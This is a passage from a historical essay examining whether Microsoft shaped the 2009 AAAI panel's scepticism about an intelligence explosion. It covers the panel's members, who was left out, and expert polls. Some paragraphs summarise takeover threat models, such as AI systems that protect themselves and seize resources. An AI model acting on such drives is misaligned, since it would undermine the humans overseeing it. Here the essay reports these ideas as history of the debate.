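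It isn't obvious that Microsoft would have wanted attention on near-term problems either. The panel's near-term list included privacy and malicious software, and Microsoft collected data about its users and sold the operating system that most computer viruses attacked. If it had wanted to distract the public, as Coca-Cola did with exercise, it would have done better to encourage speculation about the year 2050.

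The New York Times reported two more details that count against corporate influence. Tom Mitchell, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said the Asilomar meeting had made him want to be more outspoken, especially about "the vast amounts of data collected about our personal lives". Horvitz had also recently demonstrated his own system, which asked patients about their symptoms and responded with sympathy. When a mother said her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen said it was sorry to hear that. The panel's ethics subgroup raised concerns about machines like this, which appear to care but have no feelings. A chair protecting his employer's products or his own research would probably have left out that concern.

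According to The Intercept, technology companies tend to support either no regulation or rules that require technical adjustments, and to oppose laws that restrict or ban a technology. On privacy, security and explanation, the panel suggested only more research, which such companies would prefer. But AI researchers would prefer it too, since they would be doing the research.

Horvitz and Selman's interim report also doesn't mention job losses, although the scientists had told the Times a few weeks earlier that there was legitimate concern about technology destroying a widening range of jobs. The omission suited Microsoft, which sold software that automates office work, but it suited the rest of the field too, and an interim report of a few pages was bound to leave things out. Still, of all the report's gaps, this is the one that a believer in corporate influence could most reasonably cite,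 because members had been willing to discuss the subject with a newspaper.

### Professional judgement

The panel's scepticism may have reflected professional judgement. Researchers had been overestimating AI for decades. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. People who had watched such predictions fail throughout their careers had good reason to distrust new ones, and they knew first-hand how brittle the systems of 2009 were. Horvitz and Selman reported disappointment with the field's pace. If that disappointment was widespread, a panel of leading researchers would have been sceptical whoever employed its chair.

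Mitchell's interview supports this. He told the Times he had gone into the meeting thinking that the predictions of Kurzweil and Bill Joy were far off. So at least one member was sceptical before the panel met in person, although by then it had been conferring by email and phone for several months. Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, found the prospect of superintelligent machines plausible and unnerving, which makes it harder to assume that people from the computer industry will naturally play down the danger.

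This explanation needs the fewest assumptions, because it only requires that the experts said what they thought. But honest experts can still be wrong, and they can be unrepresentative of their field. If Horvitz had invited only sceptics, the panel would have misrepresented the profession even if every member had judged honestly.

Professional judgement also explains the panel's doubt better than it explains the outreach. Astronomers think astrology is nonsense, but their societies rarely set up a study of it. In the terms of reference, AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about the long-term future, so it was concerned with public feeling before the members had started work. Something other than the members' technical opinions must have persuaded AAAI that the subject was worth a response.

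### Protection of the field

Horvitz told the Times he had felt that AAAI would eventually have to take a public position, because what he called the technorati and people very concerned about intelligent machines were becoming more vocal. He thought technologists had begun to replace religion in the previous five to eight years, with ideas that resembled the Rapture, the belief that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven. The Times also mentioned the new Singularity University in Silicon Valley, which was offering its first courses that summer.

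These reasons concern publicity, and they fit a learned society that sees outsiders taking over the public discussion of its subject. Horvitz didn't cite any technical development that had made the question urgent, or anything that would matter more to Microsoft than to a university.

Universities had at least as much to lose as Microsoft. AI research had already been through two "AI winters", periods when funding shrank after results fell short of promises. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on the field for the British Science Research Council, which then cut its support. A department that relied on government grants was more exposed to such cuts than Microsoft, which had income from Windows. The public might be disappointed again if it believed Kurzweil, or demand restrictions if it believed films about killer robots. The interim report argued against predictions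 of both utopia and catastrophe, as one would expect from people protecting their field. It ended by saying that attention to societal issues would "ensure the best outcomes for AI research", and so allow society to benefit from it.

Paul Berg's warning about genetically modified food also suggests that a scientist can see the value of getting ahead of public alarm without working for a technology company. Berg, a Nobel Prize-winning biochemist with no obvious stake in software, told the Times that once the sides become entrenched, people "talk right past each other". But his comparison doesn't rule out commercial motives, because the controversy over modified food hurt seed companies as well as plant scientists. Berg also recommended engagement, which isn't the same as reassurance. The biologists at his 1975 meeting earned trust partly by accepting limits on their experiments.

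Fifteen years later, in *A Moment in Time for AI*, Horvitz (2024) gave a somewhat different account. He wrote that AI was just starting to reach real-world applications when he became AAAI president, and that he commissioned the panel to explore AI's influence on society. He presented this as part of a scientist's responsibility to the public, and didn't mention the technorati or the Rapture. Both accounts may be true, since he could have felt both responsible for the effects of AI and irritated by Kurzweil's followers. But the 2009 interview is better evidence of what prompted the panel, because he gave it at the time and had less opportunity to revise his account.

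### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations agree that the panel would be sceptical, so its scepticism alone can't decide between them. They differ about other things:

| | Corporate influence | Professional judgement | Protection of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with no company ties | Less sceptical than the panel | About as sceptical | As reassuring in public, perhaps less so in private |
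| Company employees and professors on the panel | Employees more reassuring | No consistent difference | No consistent difference |
| Problems close to Microsoft's business | Avoided or softened | Covered according to their importance | Covered if they seem manageable |
| Timing of the study | Follows new products or threatened laws | Follows technical developments | Follows publicity about AI |
| Response to rapid progress in AI | Depends on what suits the company | Members become less sceptical | Reassurance continues while alarm threatens research |

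Some of these predictions are weaker tests than they seem. For instance, if Horvitz selected people who already agreed with him, the company employees and professors on the panel would express similar views even under corporate influence. Comparing the panel with researchers outside it is a better test.

The reason is easiest to see with Bayes' rule. Let $M$ mean that Microsoft's interests made a difference to the panel, and let $R$ mean that the panel reassured the public. Then

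$$\frac{P(M \mid R)}{P(\text{not } M \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid M)}{P(R \mid \text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)}$$

The first fraction on the right measures how strongly the reassurance supports corporate influence. Suppose a panel under Microsoft's influence would have reassured the public with probability 0.9. If the probability without that influence was 0.8, the fraction is only 1.125, and the reassurance is almost no evidence of influence. If it was 0.3, the fraction is 3, and the reassurance is quite good evidence. These numbers are made up, but the probability without Microsoft's influence depends on what other AI researchers thought at the time, which can be investigated.

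### The charge that companies exaggerate the danger

Since 2023, critics have often accused technology companies of the reverse, deliberately frightening people about AI. One of these critics, Andrew Ng, was on the panel. AAAI lists him as a member, and he appears in the Asilomar photograph. He later co-founded the Google Brain research team and became chief scientist at an AI group of the Chinese company Baidu. In October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies didn't want to compete with open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. According to LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, he said that they were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", and that lobbyists had used this fear to argue for damaging laws.

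SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) also covered the interview, so there is little doubt that Ng made the charge. Business Insider summarised it as an accusation of lying, which is stronger than the words LinuxInsider quoted. The economic reasoning is that strict rules cost money to follow, and a large company can afford that cost more easily than a small rival or a group of volunteers.

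The charge started a public row. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reported that Ng seemed to be attacking Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, while Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, also criticised people who called AI an extinction threat. But Meta was releasing AI models for others to download and adapt, so laws against open-source AI would have hurt it. By Ng's reasoning, one could suspect that commercial interest shaped LeCun's reassurances as easily as Altman's warnings.

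Other writers have used the tobacco comparison to support opposite conclusions. Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco’s Playbook* (2023) accuses technology companies of infiltrating the academic institutions that study AI, with little regard for potentially catastrophic downsides. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks that AI companies have abandoned the tobacco strategy. Cigarette makers asked for more research on present harms, whereas AI executives talk about future catastrophe, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look trivial. His main evidence is the timing of a call for a moratorium on new language models, which executives including Elon Musk made in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. None of them then stopped work. Kayser-Bril thinks they probably noticed that the story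 worked, rather than planning it in a secret meeting.

Company research may have shifted in the same direction. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that corporate research on AI safety tends to focus more on aligning and testing models before release than on problems that arise in use, such as bias. In 2009 the panel wanted to shift attention away from long-term speculation and towards applications. If companies' preferences explain both the panel's position and the later research, those preferences must have changed considerably in between.

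A company's interests may change with what it sells, who its rivals are and which laws are on the way, so the same motive could produce reassurance in one decade and alarm in another. But anyone can construct such an explanation afterwards. Someone who thinks corporate influence could equally well have produced either response can give reassurance a probability of at most 0.5, because the two are alternatives and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If a panel without that influence would have reassured the public with probability 0.8, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is at most 0.625. Because this is below 1, the reassurance is evidence against corporate influence.

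To avoid this, anyone proposing a theory of corporate motive has to name the company, the product and the law or rival at issue, and work out which message the company would prefer, before looking at what people said. They then have to show that people with ties to the company gave this message more often than similar people without them, or that they changed it when the company's interests changed. Internal documents would be better evidence still, as they were with tobacco. Ng's charge meets part of this standard, because he named the rival (open source) and the kind of law that would hurt it, but his claim that companies were creating fear on purpose would still need evidence of their intent.

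It is difficult to do the same for Microsoft in 2009. It had no pending AI law to defeat, and open-source AI wasn't a serious threat to its business. Kayser-Bril's theory implies that a panel under Microsoft's influence would dwell on distant catastrophes and neglect privacy, but the panel did roughly the opposite. The tobacco theory fits better, since it predicts that people will cast doubt on the dangers of products they sell. But nobody was selling the machine whose dangers the panel doubted, and the panel asked for more work on the dangers of products that Microsoft already had.

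## Who chose the members, the questions and the wording

Horvitz was president of AAAI while working at Microsoft, so his influence on the panel could have come from either job. As president, he could start a study, invite people to join it and help decide what they discussed. Microsoft could have influenced those choices through him, or influenced the panel through other members with ties to the company.

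### The members and their employers

AAAI lists the 25 members by name only. Nearly all of them worked at universities:

| Member | Employer in 2008–09 | Known company tie in 2008–09 | In the Asilomar photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Boden | University of Sussex† | None known | Yes |
| Craig Boutilier | University of Toronto | Adviser to CombineNet | Yes |
| Greg Cooper | University of Pittsburgh† | None known | Yes |
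| Tom Dean | Google | Google employee | Yes |
| Tom Dietterich | Oregon State University | Co-founder of Strands and Smart Desktop (dates unclear) | Yes |
| Oren Etzioni | University of Washington | Founder of Farecast, which Microsoft bought in April 2008 | No |
| Barbara Grosz | Harvard University | None known | No |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft Research | Microsoft employee | Yes |
| Toru Ishida | Kyoto University† | None known | No |
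| Sarit Kraus | Bar-Ilan University | None known | No |
| Alan Mackworth | University of British Columbia† | None known | No |
| David McAllester | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | None known | Yes |
| Sheila McIlraith | University of Toronto† | None known | Yes |
| Tom Mitchell | Carnegie Mellon University | None known | Yes |
| Andrew Ng | Stanford University† | None known | Yes |
| David Parkes | Harvard University | None known | Yes |
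| Edwina Rissland | University of Massachusetts Amherst | None known | Yes |
| Bart Selman | Cornell University | None known | Yes |
| Diana Spears | University of Wyoming† | None known | Yes |
| Peter Stone | University of Texas at Austin | None known | No |
| Milind Tambe | University of Southern California | None known | Yes |
| Sebastian Thrun | Stanford University | Worked for Google on Street View | Yes |
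| Manuela Veloso | Carnegie Mellon University† | None known | Yes |
| David Waltz | Columbia University | None known | Yes |
| Michael Wellman | University of Michigan† | None known | Yes |

The employers marked † come from general biographical knowledge, not documents of the period, and Spears's is the least certain. The employers for Grosz, Kraus and Stone come from 2015 and 2016 listings. The company ties come from the CVs, web pages and press coverage of Horvitz and six others (Boutilier, Dean, Dietterich, Etzioni, Parkes and Thrun). Searching the careers of the other 18 might turn up more ties.

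Horvitz was the only Microsoft employee. Apart from him and Dean, everyone had a post at a university or an academic institute. (Despite its name, McAllester's employer is a graduate school of computer science and not a Toyota laboratory.)

Dean had taught at Brown University for two decades, but Dean (2017), in *Curriculum Vitae*, gives his main job from 2006 to 2017 as research scientist at Google, with an adjunct post at Brown from 2007. Thrun worked at both Stanford and Google, and it isn't clear how he divided his time between them during the panel. According to *The robot man*, a profile on the website deutschland.de, Google's co-founder Larry Page noticed him at a race for driverless cars in 2005 and later hired him, at first to work on Street View. Thrun, in *Sebastian Thrun*, dates Google's acquisition of the Stanford project behind Street View to 2007.

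Etzioni is the only other member with a known link to Microsoft. Romano (2008), in *Microsoft confirms purchase of Farecast travel site*, reported that Microsoft had paid around $115 million for Etzioni's business, Farecast, which predicted airfares and already supplied Microsoft's MSN Travel. Etzioni told ishitech.co.il that the negotiations took three months, and Microsoft beat another bidder. The sale was complete before the panel began its discussions in mid-2008.

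Microsoft bought Farecast and used its technology in Bing Travel, which launched in 2009. *Etzioni’s Farecast moves forward “with a Bing, not a wimper”*, a post by Etzioni's department, UW CSE, quotes a news report that he was "watching with pride", which sounds as if he no longer ran the product. He may still have felt goodwill towards Microsoft. But airfare prediction has little to do with superintelligence, and Etzioni isn't in the Asilomar photograph.

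The last two ties involve smaller companies. *Craig Boutilier's Academic Biography* lists a seat on the technical advisory board of CombineNet, a software firm, from 2001 to 2010. Dietterich describes himself in *Thomas G. Dietterich* as a co-founder of Strands, which made recommendation software, and of Smart Desktop, which later became part of the storage company EMC. He doesn't give founding dates, but both companies probably existed by 2008.

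Six members had a known tie to a company in 2008–09. Three of them worked for large technology companies, two of them for Google. If employing panel members were enough to influence the panel, Google would have had a better chance of doing so than Microsoft.

### Later jobs and unknown grants

The panel looks more corporate in hindsight because at least seven of its professors later took jobs in industry or started companies, in addition to the three members who already worked for Google or Microsoft. Boutilier joined Google in 2015, and Ng and Tambe also went there. Veloso went to the bank JPMorgan and Stone to Sony. Dietterich co-founded another company, BigML, and Etzioni co-founded Vercept, an AI start-up that Anthropic bought in 2026.

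None of the seven went to Microsoft. Parkes was a visitor at two of its research labs, apparently in about 2012, but he kept his chair at Harvard. These later moves can't have caused the panel's 2009 conclusions unless the members were already hoping for such jobs. That is hard to believe of most of them, since the big rush of professors into AI companies had not started.

The record is less complete on grants and fellowships. Neither AAAI nor the co-chairs published declarations of interest, so it is unknown whether Microsoft was funding any of the professors at the time. Abdalla and Abdalla found that Microsoft had funded about 17 per cent of the professors whose funding they could establish. At that rate, roughly four of the panel's 22 members from outside Microsoft and Google would have received Microsoft funding. The true number for 2009 is probably lower, because those figures cover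 whole careers and company money was scarcer then.

Even four grants would have given Microsoft little control. A professor with a Microsoft grant for research on, say, medical diagnosis would have had little reason to think the company cared what he said about an intelligence explosion.

### A panel of insiders

AAAI connected the members much more than any company did. Eight of the 25 served as president of the society at some point. Grosz, Waltz, Mitchell and Mackworth had already served, Horvitz was in office, and Veloso, Dietterich and Selman followed later. Mackworth was Horvitz's immediate predecessor and, if AAAI's rules were the same then as now, one of the few officers whose consent Horvitz needed for the study.

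Several members had known each other professionally for years. Dean lists a panel on challenge problems for AI at AAAI's 1996 conference that he took part in with Selman, Horvitz and Mitchell. He also studied how a program should divide limited time between thinking and acting, which is close to Horvitz's speciality. Boutilier had chaired the programme of the 2000 conference on uncertainty in AI, and Horvitz had chaired that field's association. Mitchell had supervised Etzioni's doctorate.

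The president appears to have invited eminent people whom he knew and respected. This is a common way to fill a committee, and he would not have needed his employer's help to do it. But people who have gone to the same conferences for twenty years tend to agree about which ideas to take seriously, and they may not notice what they have left out.

Microsoft Research employed many well-known AI scientists, and Horvitz managed some of them. Microsoft could easily have filled the panel with its own people, but none of Horvitz's Microsoft colleagues were on it.

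### Were there philosophers and lawyers?

Later descriptions make the panel sound broader. According to the preface of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), Horvitz brought together AI experts "along with scholars of cognitive science, philosophy, and law". *Smart machines* (Campbell 2009), the New Scientist article on the Pasadena session, had already described a panel of AI scientists, roboticists, and ethical and legal scholars.

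The member list only partly supports this. Boden, a professor of cognitive science, had trained in philosophy and written about the philosophy of AI, so she alone could account for two of the three subjects. The nearest match for law is Rissland, a computer scientist who studied how programs could reason about legal cases. The IJCAI programme lists her under the University of Massachusetts. Nobody on the list was mainly a lawyer or a professor of law.

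In the interim report, Horvitz and Selman called the members "thoughtful computer scientists" and leading AI researchers, and mentioned no other discipline. Their description fits the membership list better. The ethics subgroup's recommendation to involve ethicists and legal scholars would also have been odd if several had already taken part.

The 2016 preface is generally less reliable on details. It describes the Asilomar meeting as lasting three days, whereas AAAI says two. But four of its seven signatories (Grosz, Horvitz, Mackworth and Mitchell) had been on the panel, so they presumably didn't invent the scholars. They may have meant Boden and Rissland, or non-members whom the subgroups consulted.

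Outsiders who worked on robot ethics weren't necessarily offended. The British robot ethicist Alan Winfield recalled in Robohub's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* that a newspaper journalist phoned him in 2009 about an AAAI meeting on robot ethics. He hadn't heard of the meeting but wasn't surprised by it. He and the journalist agreed that scientists behaving responsibly made "a rather dull story".

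### Who was missing

The more serious absence was of people who had argued in print that an intelligence explosion could be disastrous. By the time of the Asilomar meeting, at least three had done so:

- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had written about the ethics of superintelligence in 2003. He warned that a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal, such as making paperclips, could pursue it at the expense of everything people care about.
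- Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had published a long chapter on AI as a global risk in 2008. He argued that an AI might improve itself very quickly, and that it could harm people without hating them.
- Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist and former professor, had argued in 2008 that advanced systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and improve their own programs, unless their designers took care to prevent it.

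None of them was a member, and neither were Good and Vinge, whom AAAI had named in the panel's terms of reference. Good was 92 and still alive when the panel met at Asilomar. *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009), a blog post signed JGF, dates his death to 5 April 2009. There is no public record of whether Horvitz considered any of these people or any of them turned him down.

How suspicious is this? Suppose that a fraction $f$ of AI researchers thought an intelligence explosion was a serious danger, and that Horvitz had filled the other 24 places by drawing names at random. The probability of getting nobody with that view is

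$$P(\text{none}) = (1 - f)^{24}$$

If $f$ was 2 per cent, the probability of the absence is about 62 per cent, so it would be unsurprising. If $f$ was 10 per cent, the probability falls to about 8 per cent. The absence is therefore evidence of biased selection only if the view was reasonably common in the profession. AAAI's preference for its own members on committees would also have made a philosopher such as Bostrom, or an independent writer such as Yudkowsky, less likely to be chosen.

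But AAAI had asked the panel to review and respond to concerns about loss of control, and a group that has to respond to an argument should hear from someone who defends it, even if most of the profession disagrees. A representative sample is therefore the wrong standard for this part of the study. Inviting Omohundro for an afternoon would have taken little effort, and he could have objected if members were answering a weaker argument than the one he had made.

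McAllester partly filled this gap, since he expected computers to start improving themselves within a few decades, but he also hoped to bring this about. The panel therefore had a member who could argue that an intelligence explosion was likely, but perhaps nobody who had argued that it would be dangerous.

AI researchers had this conversation at the 2013 IJCAI conference, where Stuart Russell of Berkeley chaired a session on what would happen if AI succeeded. *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013) lists the other speakers as Bryson herself, Thrun, the former AAAI president Henry Kautz and Anders Sandberg, from Bostrom's institute. Bryson remembered the discussion as "intense but cordial". Sandberg, one of the five speakers, was the kind of participant the 2009 panel lacked. The subject was better known by 2013, so the comparison is a little unfair to Horvitz, but it makes it hard to argue that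 inviting such a guest to an AI meeting in 2009 would have been unthinkable.

Horvitz most likely looked for distinguished AI researchers and didn't think of the people who wrote these warnings as part of that group. A professor in his position could easily have done the same. Microsoft's interests would also explain the omission, but they aren't needed to account for it.

### Invitations and money

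Horvitz probably invited the members himself. The 2016 preface, which he co-signed, credits him with having "assembled" the group. In his 2014 memo, though, Horvitz wrote that "we commissioned" the study during his presidency, without explaining who else he meant. He may have meant AAAI's other officers or Selman, or he may have written "we" out of modesty. Nobody has published the invitations, a list of those who declined, or an account of how Selman became co-chair.

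Neither AAAI's page on the panel nor the interim report names a funder for the Asilomar meeting. AAAI runs large conferences and could have afforded a weekend for about twenty people. Microsoft, a government agency or the members' universities might have contributed. AAAI's accounts and minutes from 2008 and 2009 would be the best place to find out.

Microsoft helped pay for the conference at which the panel presented its findings. IJCAI (2009) acknowledges support from Microsoft Research, Google, IBM, Boeing, Toyota and the US government agencies NASA, the National Science Foundation and DARPA. These organisations sponsored the whole conference, of which the panel had one hour. A simpler explanation for the panel's place there may be that Boutilier was the conference's programme chair.

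Microsoft Research lists the panel's work among its online publications, but this is weak evidence that the company regarded the study as its own, because research labs routinely list whatever their staff have written. Microsoft Research created the entry for the Asilomar highlights in November 2016, more than seven years after the meeting, and its entry for the interim report names AAAI as the publisher.

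### The questions and the wording

The terms of reference are unsigned. They were online by 28 July 2009, when Wallach and Allen linked to a description of the panel's goals, but they must have been written before the panel finished its work, because they describe what it "will" do. Horvitz commissioned the study as AAAI president, so he most likely wrote or at least approved them.

If so, he gave the panel difficult questions, including the loss of human control. JGF thought the official mission was "more ambitious" than the Times article suggested. A chair who wanted to protect Microsoft from a discussion of dangerous AI could have limited the study to healthcare and education.

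The division of labour also gave others room to disagree with Horvitz. McAllester, Tambe and Waltz chaired the three focus groups, and none of them worked for Microsoft. McAllester, whose views differed from Horvitz's, led the group on pace and control. Horvitz may not have known those views when the groups were formed, but someone carefully trying to manipulate the panel would have found out.

Horvitz had more control over the wording. Only he and Selman signed the interim report, and they decided what to include from several months of discussions in a few pages. It isn't known who drafted which sentences or whether the other members approved the text. McAllester later said that many people had supported the phrase about low likelihood, which implies that at least this part had been discussed beyond the two of them.

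Selman's co-authorship limits what Horvitz could have done for Microsoft. Selman was a Cornell professor with no known tie to the company, and he had his own reputation to consider. If Horvitz had inserted a sentence that served his employer and misrepresented the discussion, Selman would have had to let it pass or miss it. But Selman wouldn't have corrected a bias he shared, and a Cornell professor and a Microsoft scientist could easily have shared a general impatience with talk of the singularity.

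### What Horvitz told the press

Horvitz and Selman chose to leave Good out of the interim report. Horvitz knew about Good's idea and had been explaining it to a journalist.

The evidence is a comment on JGF's blog. JGF had guessed that John Markoff, who wrote the New York Times article about the panel, found the 1965 origin of the intelligence explosion on Wikipedia. A commenter replied that his history of the singularity came instead "from my interview with Eric Horvitz". The comment appears under the name "Unknown", but it is in the first person, and JGF took it to be from Markoff and corrected the post. Markoff probably did write it, since hardly anyone else would have had a reason to.

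Times readers learned from Horvitz in July that a mathematician, Good, had proposed the idea, but Horvitz's August report with Selman mainly discussed Kurzweil, novels and films. This matters because a worry is easier to dismiss if it seems to come from films than from a mathematician. But if Horvitz had been trying to hide the idea's respectable origins, he wouldn't have told the Times about them first. He and Selman may have left out the history to save space, or because they were writing about popular fears and Good was not a popular author.

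Horvitz was the main voice in Markoff's article, which quotes only one other panel member, Mitchell. The roles are more evenly spread in Campbell's article, where Dietterich, the professor from Oregon, said that "perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries", while Horvitz warned that people were close to creating systems too complex and opaque to understand. This isn't what one would expect if Horvitz, the Microsoft employee, had been there to calm people down.

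Campbell mentioned one Microsoft product, a traffic system called Clearflow, as an example of AI already in use. Horvitz may have suggested it, since it came out of his own research. Company scientists often bring their employers small benefits like this, and Campbell also cited robot vacuum cleaners and a system for spotting drowning swimmers.

### The president's power and the employer's

Horvitz started the study, probably chose most of its members and approved its questions, then co-wrote its only report and explained it to the press. All of this influence came with the AAAI presidency or with chairing the panel. A Stanford professor elected by AAAI's members in 2005 would have had the same opportunities.

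This doesn't clear Microsoft completely, because the company could have influenced the panel through Horvitz's power as president. If it had shaped his outlook over fifteen years, it would not have needed a second employee on the panel. But evidence of this influence would have to show that he thought differently from comparable researchers who had never worked for Microsoft. His choices as chair don't show this. He left out the people who had written the warnings, which a company might have liked, but he also put loss of control on the agenda and let a believer in the AI chain reaction lead the group that discussed it.

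## Whether researchers outside the panel thought differently

If Microsoft's influence made the panel more sceptical, comparable researchers outside the panel should have been less sceptical. AAAI published an email address for comments on the study, but there is no sign that it surveyed its members. The comparison therefore depends on polls that others ran for their own purposes. Most of them asked when human-level AI would arrive, and only a few asked about superintelligence or danger.

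### Polls from before the interim report

The oldest of these polls did cover loss of control. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes his summary of their answers on whether machines might ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who replied called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

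The half who dismissed the danger did so before Microsoft was founded in 1975, so the company can't have influenced them. The other half took it seriously, so opinion was more divided than Horvitz and Selman suggested in 2009. The word "ultimate" in Michie's question may explain some of the difference, because someone could think a takeover likely in the end and still not expect it for centuries.

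The next useful poll was in July 2006 at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years since the summer project that launched the field. Horvitz, Selman and Rissland, who were all later on the panel, gave talks there. Participants chose the earliest date by which machines would simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Müller and Bostrom got the unpublished results from the organisers. Of 123 voters, 50 said it would take more than 50 years and 50 said it would never happen. The other 23 expected it within 50 years.

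This audience was, if anything, more sceptical than the panel. The panel's members all agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle, whereas two fifths of the voters at Dartmouth said "never". (One can think something possible and still expect that nobody will ever do it, but probably not many voters had that in mind.)

*AI@50 Survey* (2014), a page by AI Impacts, a project that collects forecasts about AI, cautions that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness. The other votes from the same day support the second point. When asked whether people would ever understand the brain's mental steps well enough to simulate human thought, 21 per cent of 89 voters said never, but only 14 per cent of 110 said never about understanding the brain's architecture. So much of the scepticism may have come from the phrase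 "every other aspect".

The poll closest in time to the panel gave the opposite result. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI, held in Washington in March 2009, within weeks of the Asilomar meeting. They were asked when a machine would pass the Turing test by holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a person. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median answers were a 10 per cent chance by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. Four of the 21 put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity above 60 per cent, whether a company, the US military or an open-source project built the machine.

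The AGI-09 group was clearly less sceptical than the panel, as the corporate-influence explanation predicts. But its members had chosen to attend a conference whose purpose was to build human-level AI, and few people do that if they think it is centuries away. Six were PhD students and one was a patent attorney. Two others were researchers at major corporations and three led research at information technology organisations, so about a quarter of the sample may have worked in industry. On the panel, only Horvitz, Dean and Thrun worked for technology companies. The AGI-09 group's optimism would be surprising if working in industry made people sceptical about AI.

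Goertzel and colleagues thought their results broadly agreed with the AI@50 poll, and that both showed significant numbers of informed people expecting human-level AI around the middle of the century. That is a generous reading of the AI@50 poll, in which 100 of 123 people answered "more than 50 years" or "never". The AGI-09 and AI@50 respondents disagreed sharply, and the panel's view was somewhere between theirs. The panel accepted that human-level AI was possible, as the AGI-09 respondents did, but like most of the AI@50 respondents it doubted that anything dramatic was close.

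### Leading researchers after the panel

Müller and Bostrom ran a survey between November 2012 and May 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They wrote to four groups and received 170 replies out of a possible 549. Answers from people who belonged to more than one group count in each.

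| Group | Replies | Even chance of human-level AI by | Chance of superintelligence within 2 years of it | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of it | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
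| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 8% |

The last column gives averages, and the other estimates are medians. The last three columns assume that human-level AI will exist at some point.

The most-cited authors are the best match for the panel. Müller and Bostrom describe them as mostly technical researchers, older than the average academic, with many from the United States, and the same is true of the panel. (The ranking came from Microsoft's academic search engine, but it only counted citations.)

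For an intelligence explosion, multiplying this group's median answers gives

$$P(\text{explosion from human-level AI by 2050}) \approx 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$$

if superintelligence has to follow within two years. This is only a rough estimate, because the product of two medians needn't be the median of the products, and the 5 per cent might be different for a machine that arrived early. Still, 2.5 per cent fits the panel's phrase "low likelihood" quite well. With 30 years instead of two, the same calculation gives a 25 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2080. So these researchers doubted a sudden explosion, but many of them thought that a slower path to superintelligence was a real possibility in the lifetime of their grandchildren.

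They also gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8 per cent, and another 13 per cent to an outcome that was bad on balance. Even if 8 per cent is low, it is hardly comforting. The panel's doubts were therefore fairly normal among leading researchers, but its reassuring tone may not have been. If the panel was more reassuring than its members' peers, concern for the field's reputation could explain the difference just as easily as Microsoft's influence.

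The four-year gap is another possible reason. Neural networks had a famous success in image recognition in 2012, and some of the authors may have changed their minds since 2009. Müller and Bostrom also heard nothing from 71 of the 100. Researchers who thought the subject silly had little reason to fill in the form, so the average for all 100 could well be below 8 per cent.

People from the two more theoretical or AGI-minded conferences put the chance of catastrophe at 18 and 24 per cent, against 6 and 8 per cent in the two more technical groups. A panel of 25 technical researchers would therefore probably sound less worried than one with more philosophers and AGI enthusiasts, regardless of who employed its chair. But the pattern isn't completely reliable. Sandberg and Bostrom had surveyed 35 people at the Winter Intelligence Conference in 2011 and found no real differences between philosophers,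 AI researchers and other academics. The respondents' median date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI was also 2050.

Etzioni, who had been on the panel, organised a poll in March 2016. He disliked how Bostrom had used surveys in *Superintelligence* and wanted to know what leading researchers thought. At his request, AAAI sent an anonymous question to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it recognises for significant and sustained contributions to AI. He reported in MIT Technology Review (2016) that the question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years and 25 per cent chose never.

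The Fellows are the closest of all these groups to the panel in standing, and 74 of the 80 who answered thought superintelligence was more than 25 years off or would never come. They weren't fully independent of the panel, because many of its members were Fellows and could have answered, but those members were far too few to produce this result.

Etzioni took the poll as evidence that most experts didn't see superintelligence as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objecting that he hadn't addressed Bostrom's argument for why superintelligence would be dangerous. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in the poll, so the majority Etzioni counted as sceptical included one of the best-known people warning about AI. The option also covered everything from 2042 to the distant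 future, so the most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey, who gave a 25 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2080, could have chosen it too.

### A panel without a recorded vote

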